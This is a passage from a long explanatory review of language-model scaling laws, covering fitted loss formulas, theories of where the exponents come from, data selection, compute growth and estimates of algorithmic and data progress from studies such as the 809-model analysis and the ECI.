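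It is also possible that the laws mainly describe one way of training models on one kind of data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by Bi and colleagues that found a lower optimal number of tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers, found that differences in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check their conclusions.

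Even the form of the formula is uncertain. Chinchilla's version adds the performance shortfall from a small model to the shortfall from limited data, while Kaplan's lets the two interact. *Skaling* (2026) combines the two approaches. On one large set of training runs, the combined formula cut prediction error by about two thirds for larger models and by more than half for larger datasets, but hardly at all for the furthest extrapolations.

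A scaling law's accuracy also depends on which training runs it is fitted to. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, N and D always rise together and the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that laws fitted to such runs poorly predict results at other ratios. On average, Chinchilla's formula explained 78% of the variation in those cases and Kaplan's 50%. This matters in practice because developers now routinely train small models on far more text than the compute-optimal amount.

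A better learner could improve on the present curve in two ways: by needing less compute at every level of loss, or by raising the exponent. If a method needed a third of the compute at every level, the next halving of reducible loss would still take 49 times the compute by the corrected fit. Doubling the exponent would reduce that to 7 times, and ten times the compute would then remove 56% of the reducible loss. Ord thinks that algorithmic progress so far has been of the first kind. He suggests that the second may be possible because people reach general intelligence without reading the internet. A curve fitted to today's methods can't rule that out, but it gives no evidence that anyone is close to finding such a method.

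### Where the exponents come from

The potential gain from a better learning algorithm depends partly on why loss follows a power law. If the exponents come from language itself, a new algorithm may only ever reduce the data or compute needed to reach a given loss by a constant factor.

One explanation starts from Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Suppose that skills and facts follow a similar pattern, that a model learns them in order of frequency, and that each is equally useful whenever it comes up. Then the early ones lower the loss a lot and the later ones hardly at all. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to k^(−(1+γ)), a model with room for n skills has a remaining loss proportional to n^(−γ), which is a power law in model size.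 If the model also has to see each skill a fixed number of times, loss falls with data as D^(−γ/(1+γ)), which is slower because it takes a lot of text for rare skills to appear often enough.

This simple version fits the original Chinchilla constants fairly well. A model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, and the fitted value was 0.28. It fits the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues badly, since a model-size exponent of 0.35 implies a data exponent of 0.26 and the fitted value is 0.37. So the correction matters for theory as well as for compute budgets.

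Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, derive the usual form of a scaling law from Zipf frequencies in a toy model that predicts each word from only the previous one. Limited capacity is enough to produce the law, and their curves closely match experiments on real text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict the actual data exponents from two measurements of the text: how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how fast the next token becomes more predictable as the context gets longer. Roughly speaking, more data lets a model pick up fainter, longer-range patterns, and the second measurement gives how much those patterns improve prediction. The predictions closely matched results for two language model architectures on two text datasets,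 without any constants adjusted to fit.

On the other hand, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, showed that scaling laws can arise without power-law correlations in the data. They trained transformers, the standard type of network in language models, on random walks around a graph, which lack such correlations, and still found scaling laws. But the exponents changed steadily when they trained on increasingly simplified imitations of language, so the data does affect the exponents.

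None of this settles how much depends on the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues tested only transformers, and a very different learner might extract the same patterns at a different rate. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), the rigorous theory doesn't yet cover transformers, and researchers still need a theory of how the exponents change with the training procedure.

### Choosing examples instead of adding them

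A learner could also change the data it gets. Scaling studies usually add text mostly at random, and as a dataset grows, a new example is increasingly likely to repeat something the model has already learned. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher and colleagues (2022) studied ranking the examples and keeping only the most useful. In theory, with a good enough ranking, error could fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, faster than any power law. In their experiments on three image datasets, error fell faster than a power law, though the exponential rate remains only a possibility.

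This method counts only the examples that remain after pruning. Someone has to collect the larger pool first, so the method saves compute but doesn't help a developer who is short of data.

Later results have been mixed. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods that score each example generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less, which is where the largest gains should be. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) had more success by generating difficult images instead of searching for them. Its method matched the results of ordinary generated data with 7.5 times fewer images on a task with 100 categories and 20 times fewer on the full ImageNet. Selecting too strictly still made the results worse.

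The best way to select training examples seems to depend on how much data there is. Earlier theory, as summarised in *Hard Way, The Only Way* (2026), favours keeping only the hardest examples when there are plenty for the complexity of the problem, and keeping as many as possible when there are few. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) adds that the best choice also depends on whether the labels are correct and whether the selection method is reliable. Labels plausibly matter because a mislabelled example looks like a hard one.

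*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) reports a small experiment in which an already trained language model learned from about 1,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. On hard questions, the model scored 28.4% after training on a random selection and 33.6% after training on a selection made to resemble the test questions. Doubling the amount of data raised the score by 7 points, more than careful selection did, even though the selection had the unfair advantage of using the test questions. Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* that the best subset depends on the task and the budget. Selection can clearly help, but experiments on images and small amounts of extra training don't show that it would beat the power law in a large language model's main training run.

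### From lower loss to useful ability

People care about loss mainly because they expect a model with lower loss to be more useful. Lower loss does tend to go with better performance, but the gains vary across tasks. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's total loss was only about 1% lower than Gopher's, yet it scored 7.6 points higher on MMLU. It also scored an average of 10.7 points higher than Gopher on 62 varied tasks from a collection called BIG-bench, though it did worse on four of them.

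One reason is that loss depends on the probability of the right token, while a task may depend on which token the model ranks as most likely. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (Yue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this ranking directly. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 35% and the model always outputs the most likely token. If the right token rises from 30% to 40%, the loss on it falls from 1.20 to 0.92 and the answer becomes correct. If it then rises to 50%, the loss falls to 0.69 and the answer stays the same. Loss can therefore fall smoothly while performance on a task jumps suddenly or doesn't change.

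Researchers often predict benchmark scores from loss by fitting an S-shaped curve. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, found that no simple family of curves fits every task, because some scores rise steadily, some level off and some get worse with scale. Across 66 tasks, S-shaped curves had an average error of 3.56%. A neural network that predicted scores from losses on individual tokens and earlier scores on the task had an average error of 1.99%. Both errors are small enough to be useful for planning, but because theneural network needs earlier scores, it is less useful for predicting an ability that hasn't begun to appear.

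Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) draw a similar distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*. The claim that error falls as a power of compute can be tested because it predicts definite numbers. But they argue that no one can test the claim that new abilities will unexpectedly emerge as error falls unless someone specifies which abilities and when. Hu and colleagues' forecasts are specific enough to test, but they concern known tasks.

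In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues that scaling laws reliably predict only the loss from the main training run. She cites models with 8 billion parameters, such as one of Meta's Llama 3 models, that outperform older ones with more than 170 billion. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because training a small model on a very large amount of text can take a lot of compute. Her stronger point is that training a model to follow instructions, or letting it look things up, can make it much more useful for little extra training compute. Scaling laws for the main run don't account for these gains.

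CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that a model's pass rate in programming would rise from about 65% to 75% as its training budget grew from $10 million to $100 million, then to 80% at $1 billion and 90% at $1 trillion. When CSET published these predictions, the best recorded pass rates were already higher than these figures, because people had found better ways to use existing models.

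## Have language models improved in step with training compute?

Scaling laws come from experiments that keep the training method fixed. The models that companies release differ in their training text, their methods and the further training they get after the main run, so it is harder to isolate the effect of compute on their scores. Those scores still show how much compute has mattered in practice.

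### How fast training compute has grown

*AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. Later estimates are lower. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues, found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months since, or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* shows that training compute for notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, mostly because developers spent more.

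Training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year as the year before. Multiplying these two rates gives roughly the fivefold yearly growth in compute.

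Much less is known about the newest models. The largest run on Epoch AI's list, for Grok 4, dates from 2025. If the trend held, a run finished a year later would have used five times as much compute, about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the companies with the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish the figures needed to check, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, thinks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could be larger than the company's earlier public models, because it did well on a knowledge test where accuracy tends to rise with model size. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, but these totals aren't limited to training.

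Growth may also have slowed, even if an average that starts in 2020 doesn't show it. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that growth would fall to about 3.5-fold a year, partly because companies couldn't keep making training runs longer.

### What 809 models show

The most direct study of released models is by Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They then fitted this equation:

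ln(y/(1 − y)) = constant + b × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

Here y is the score corrected for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds, so the effect of compute can stay the same size while the score levels off near 100%. The period term measures efficiency gains shared by the whole field, and the company term measures whether one developer gets more from its compute than others. The model term is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

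They estimate b at 0.79, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%, or from 80% to about 90%. Dividing any other term by b gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first and last of the three periods, which is equivalent to 0.69/0.79 = 0.87 tenfold increases, or 7.5 times the compute.

Meta's Llama 2-70B was the best model in the first period, scoring 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, scoring 84.6%. By the researchers' figures, compute grew about 5,000-fold between them.

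| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by the field | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. The increase in compute alone would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. The negative last term means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2-70B was by Meta's.

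Mertens and colleagues also attribute 77% of Llama 2-70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute, and they base their headline figure of 80–90% at the frontier on these estimates. The percentages are shares of each model's performance, not of the improvement from one to the other. They also depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, so the changes in the table are easier to interpret.

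Compute matters much less across the full set of models, where it explains 32% of the variation in scores. Nearly half the variation remains unexplained after accounting for compute, period and company. Even within a single company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after allowing for release dates. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the gap was 186-fold.

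The compute needed for a fixed level of ability also fell quickly. Among the major developers, the smallest training run that scored 15% shrank 50-fold, or about 8,000-fold if small developers are included. Distillation may explain some of this, because the researchers count "teacher models" among a company's possible secrets but leave out the compute used to train them.

### How well the result holds up

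Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so their estimate of the effect of compute includes the benefit of extra text. Their result is evidence that bigger training runs, with more compute and more text, produced most of the improvement in frontier models.

The frontier result also depends on uncertain compute estimates for a few very large models. The study uses an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10²⁷, for GPT-4.5, which is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. The GPT-4.5 estimate comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose estimates the researchers call very uncertain. But the result would hold even if this one were eight times too high. If GPT-4.5 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, compute would have grown about 630-fold since Llama 2-70B, and at the same value of b it would account for 2.2 of the 2.5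 points.

A second check, which left out the 16 models from that website, is less reassuring. Compute was still the largest contributor, at +1.5, but the researchers overestimated the compute for DeepSeek-V3, which became the best model in the last period, with a score of 73.2%. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and DeepSeek reports that it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The researchers' figure of 10^25.8 FLOP is what the 6ND rule gives with all 671 billion parameters. The rule assumes that every parameter is used for each token, so N should be 37 billion, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 18 times less.

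With that correction, compute grew only about fourfold between Llama 2-70B and DeepSeek-V3. At the same value of b, this explains about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds. That figure is rough, because a proper correction would require refitting the whole equation, which would also change b. Still, the check doesn't seem to confirm the main result. The overcount may also partly explain why DeepSeek looks so inefficient in the study, at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, compared with 60.5 times for Microsoft.

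Nearly all of the estimated shared progress came between the first period and the second, with none between the second and the third. It would be surprising if the field had stopped becoming more efficient in mid-2024. The mix of models probably contributes to this pattern, since 770 of the entries derive from only 211 base models and many are adaptations by small developers.

Finally, the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning. The researchers excluded ten of them, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the compute the models use while answering. With those ten included, frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale was still the largest factor.

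### Llama 3 8B against Falcon 180B

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker draws nearly the opposite lesson from released models, arguing that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. She cites the small Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she also plots two years of entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and finds a systematic trend. Hooker had already asked whether bigger is always better in an essay about regulation, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024).

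The amount of text each model was trained on also makes it possible to compare their compute. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to the newsletter AI Snake Oil, and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, according to its developers.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (September 2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 19 | 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
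| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

Llama has less than a twentieth of Falcon's parameters but used about a fifth as much compute. That is still a large disadvantage, and Llama's extra training text doesn't explain how it overcame it. If both models had used the same kind of text and the same methods, the corrected Chinchilla formula would predict a loss of about 1.93 for Falcon and 2.02 for Llama, although this takes the formula well outside the range where it is reliable. Something else must have improved, such as the quality of the text, the training method or the further training after the main run, but the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

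It is also less clear-cut than it sounds. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and it assumes that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise. Fitting all the scores together allows comparison between models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The zero point is arbitrary, but a gain of 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

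Epoch AI gives Llama 3 8B a score of 116.3 (90% range 108.7 to 119.3) and Falcon 180B a score of 111.7 (90% range 103.6 to 118.6). Llama 3 8B is probably better, but the ranges overlap a good deal. Llama 2-70B is a useful second comparison because Meta made it too, using slightly more compute than for Llama 3 8B. It scored 113.6, so within nine months Meta had produced a model that was at least roughly as good with a ninth of the parameters.

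None of this shows that larger training runs had stopped helping. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family is a fairer test. Meta trained each size within a family on about the same amount of text, so nearly all the extra compute in the comparison below comes from extra parameters.

| Models | Increase in compute | Increase in ECI | ECI points per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
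| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 10-fold | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 9-fold | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B to 405B | 6-fold | 3.5 | 5 |

The larger model scored higher each time. The gains get smaller, which could be a sign of Hooker's diminishing returns. But enlarging a model without giving it more text uses compute inefficiently, so these figures probably understate what a well-planned larger run would achieve.

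Hooker disagrees with Mertens and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Both use the Open LLM Leaderboard and find small models catching up with older large ones. Better methods can substantially reduce the compute a developer needs to match today's abilities. But Mertens and colleagues' claim about compute concerns the best model at any given time, so small models beating older large ones is little evidence for or against it.

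### GPT-5 did better with less

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are harder to reconcile with the view that compute drives the frontier, because GPT-5 was the leading model when it came out. In a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Yafah Edelman and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Yet Epoch AI gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, an ECI of 150, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5, released that February. This 12.4-point gap is nearly as large as the one between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, which differ 50-fold in compute.

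Edelman and colleagues attribute the fall in total training compute to OpenAI's focus on scaling up post-training, the training that follows the main run, on a smaller model. Reinforcement learning is a large part of post-training for reasoning models, and each practice attempt takes more compute on a bigger model. Redwood Research thought that GPT-4.5 probably hadn't had very effective reinforcement learning because the model's size made it inconvenient. OpenAI reported using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1. So even though the total fell, compute was still growing quickly in the part of training where OpenAI thought it would help most.

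DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek made R1 by adding reinforcement learning to V3's base model, and released it less than a month after V3. On the ECI, V3 scored 133.1 and R1 scored 139.7, and their 90% ranges don't overlap. The main training run can't explain the difference because both models share it.

These cases show that total training compute is a poor guide to which of two models is better when their training methods differ. They don't show that compute has become unimportant, since reasoning models use extra compute every time they answer, which training totals leave out. Edelman and colleagues also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI scored at 166 in September 2026. Without a reliable figure for its training compute, it is hard to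 know whether that prediction was right.

### Capability has sped up more than known compute

Epoch AI fits one line to the best non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5, and another to the best reasoning models since September 2024. The first rises by 6 ECI points a year and the second by 14. If models had improved in step with training compute, compute growth would have had to more than double on a logarithmic scale, from fivefold a year to more than fortyfold. Public estimates show no sign of such an increase.

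The largest known training run, Grok 4's, didn't produce a clear leader either. Grok 4 scored 146.9, about the same as OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier and scored 147.1.

The Llama families gained between 5 and 15 ECI points for each tenfold increase in training compute, which gives a very rough idea of how much compute could have contributed. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would add about 3 to 11 points a year. That could account for all of the earlier trend, but only a quarter to three quarters of the later one. The rest would have to come from better methods and data, including the shift to reinforcement learning, or from the extra compute that models use while answering. Redwood Research went further in May 2025, guessing that most of the previous two years' progress had come from better algorithms. On that view, a new model trained with only GPT-4's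 compute wouldn't be much worse than o3.

The ECI could make progress look faster than it is, because developers can train for particular benchmarks. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That month, Epoch AI also changed how it calculates the index, so later scores may not be directly comparable with the ones here.

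The missing compute figures are a bigger problem. Epoch AI still describes AI progress as "dominated by scale". If the compute used in the leading companies' unpublished training runs has grown much faster than fivefold a year, it could explain more of the recent speed-up than these estimates suggest.

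## How much of the progress came from better algorithms and better data?

Growth in training compute probably doesn't account for all of the recent improvement in language models. Better algorithms and better data are the most likely explanations for the rest, and researchers have tried to measure their contribution by estimating how much compute they save. By most estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls several-fold a year, but the exact rate is very uncertain. Recent experiments suggest that much of the saving comes from better data and from one change of architecture whose benefit grows with the amount of compute a developer has.

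### How to measure a saving in compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines it by comparing how much compute two training methods need to reach the same performance. If the old method needs C FLOP and the new one needs C/f, the gain is f. The same gain is used to calculate effective compute.

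Hernandez and Brown (2020) made an early measurement of algorithmic progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off a wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, then trained a series of later networks and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Moore's law would have made computation 11 times cheaper over the same period.

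The figure of 44 depends on fairly arbitrary choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes over the data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy on an image task halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks. Only the newest models can reach 88%, so the trend for that target covers a short period in which developers were rapidly improving on a record.

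### An estimate from 231 language models

Retraining a decade of language models at full size would be very expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, instead collected published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, another standard collection of text. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token becomes more valuable every year:

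L = A/(N·e^(aY))^α + B/(D·e^(bY))^β

Y is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the yearly rates of improvement. If b is 0.5, for example, a token is equivalent to about 1.6 tokens from the year before. The researchers tried around 90 versions of the formula. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of roughly threefold a year.

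The trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, while actual training compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation, and no comparison in their data shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. They also used Shapley values to divide the improvement in performance among its causes. This method averages each cause's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. In the invented example of two methods and two computers, it would give the computer 73% of the credit, halfway between the 40% and 107% that the two orders gave. For language models, Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and datasets and 5–40% to better algorithms.

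The formula treats everyone's algorithms as equally good at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this could seriously bias the result, because companies decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If a company with excellent algorithms collects no more data because it is already ahead, models with little data will do surprisingly well. The fit will then underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to the passing of time. If the companies with the best algorithms also collect the most data, the estimated rate of progress will instead be too low. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a moderate correlation between algorithms and data produced estimates of 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

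He suspects the first case applies. Controlled experiments put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit puts it at about 0.04. Doubling the data would therefore cut the data term by 23% according to the experiments but by less than 3% according to the fit. Taken at face value, this gap means the fit overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for that would lengthen a halving time of eight months to six years.

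Whitfill stresses that this is a first pass and that the two figures could differ for many other reasons. One likely reason is that Ho and colleagues mostly leave out the irreducible loss. Their exponent then describes total loss, which falls much more slowly, just as Kaplan's exponent for data was only 0.095. That would lower both β and the yearly term but leave their ratio much the same. The ninefold correction is therefore probably far too large, but the objection to the method still holds. Answering it would require experiments that vary algorithms and compute separately.

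### How fast is progress now?

Later estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated progress in three ways. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted another statistical model. A further analysis looked at the most compute-efficient models released from 2023 to 2025. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, collected the results in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter:

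| Estimate | Fall in compute needed per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with updated data | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| The same, with a simpler regression | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| The same, comparing individual models | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 around a best guess of 20 |

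The last estimate measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to match a level of ability falls after a developer first reaches it. The analysis combined Epoch AI's compute figures with scores from Artificial Analysis and fitted a separate line for each of a dozen levels of ability. The median line fell 16-fold a year, and a weighted average fell nearly 60-fold. But the individual lines ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and some were based on only two or three models.

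Catch-up can be fast because developers can distil the model that got there first into a smaller one, and they already know that the goal is achievable. But these figures may exaggerate its speed. Newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and the questions may have leaked into their training data. Many are also reasoning models, which shift some of the computing from training to use. Imitating last year's best model with less compute also doesn't show that the same techniques would reduce the compute needed to train next year's best model.

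Estimates from small samples can also be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold efficiency gain were repeated every month for a year, the total gain would be 5¹², or about 240 million-fold.

In February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that the gain was tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This is higher than his 2024 estimate partly because it includes post-training, where a single technique has typically improved models as much as using 5 to 30 times the compute would. He describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that several different methods would all show rapid progress by coincidence. He also points to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does much better on MMLU. That comparison alone implies a gain of 2 to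 5 times a year.

Ho finds his figure hard to explain, though. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make DeepSeek's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. The two models' designs don't differ nearly enough for that to seem plausible.

### One large change that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

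| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the signals before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a method of adjusting the parameters, instead of the older SGD | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network's layers | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains are small, and they don't multiply. When the researchers undid four of the changes together, the model needed only 1.33 times the compute, although multiplying the separate results predicted 3.55 times. The modern parts seem to work best together, so replacing one with an older part does more harm than that part's own quality would suggest. Even compared with an LSTM, the network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer, the total gain was only 7.9 times at this scale.

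The result changed when they compared training runs of different sizes. For each type of network, they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the rest. Loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM, where C is training compute. With different exponents, the gap keeps widening. If the two networks reach the same loss, the LSTM's compute divided by the Transformer's grows as

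C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = C^0.39

where C is now the Transformer's compute. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4. Within the experiments it rose from 7.9 to 29. Sanderson and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that the move to Transformers might work like this, and they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 at about 10¹⁹ FLOP. By contrast, a Transformer without the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same exponent as a modern one, so those improvements are worth about the same at any size.

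Switching from Kaplan's scaling advice to Chinchilla's also matters more at larger scales, because the two recommend increasingly different models as budgets grow. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023:

- The change from LSTMs to Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule saves a factor of 352.
- The change to Chinchilla's rule saves another 3.7.
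- Everything else saves 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts designs, for which they took a figure from earlier studies.

These factors multiply to about 3,360. The researchers therefore compare the factors' logarithms, and the first two account for 88% of the logarithmic total. The 22,000 is about 6.5 times as large as 3,360, and the gap could come from better data, inventions the researchers didn't test, or errors in their exponents.

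The estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the 2023 figure is some 65,000 times larger. If the gap between the exponents were 25% smaller or larger while the curves still agreed at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain would be 485 or 35,860, respectively. LSTMs may also scale better than they did in these experiments, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while the team found very little published work on scaling LSTMs.

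*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) overstates the evidence when it says that Gundlach and colleagues "show conclusively" that progress in algorithms has favoured large scales. The experiments do show that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range tested, and the two changes still account for most of the progress when the exponents vary. But nobody has trained an LSTM with 10²² FLOP to see whether it falls so far behind.

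### How much came from better data?

AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a different explanation in his essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. He argues that the core methods changed little between 2022 and 2024, while the training data changed enormously. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2, and gets far better results mainly because its training data replaces random web pages with large amounts of mathematics, code and exam-style questions, much of it generated by other models. He compares this to coaching a child for an exam, after which the child scores much higher but may know less about everything the exam leaves out. He expects, for example, that Llama 2 knows more than Qwen3 about obscure internet forums.

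He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI developers as far as he can tell. That revenue shows that developers value the data, but it doesn't measure how much compute the data saves. Millidge proposed a better test, which is to train old and new architectures on old and new data and see whether the architecture or the data makes the bigger difference.

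An experiment published in September 2026 did this on a small scale. The researchers chose a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, which contains pages that a trained classifier picked out as useful from a much larger sweep of the web. The researchers trained models on combinations of recipe and text collection, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

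At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute (1.51 times per year), and six years of better recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much (1.24 times per year). Together, they had the same effect as using about 15 times as much compute (1.57 times per year). Multiplying the separate gains would give 44 times, which is more than 15, so these gains overlap too.

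The direction of the result supports Millidge, but the ratio between data and recipes could easily be different for a leading model. The largest run used about one sixty-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute. A tiny model can store little, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one can train on poor text and still learn what is useful. Very strict selection can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it has to make dozens of passes over it. Many recipe improvements also have little effect in small runs because they are meant to stop training from breaking down in very large models or to let a model handle long documents, and neither problem came up here.

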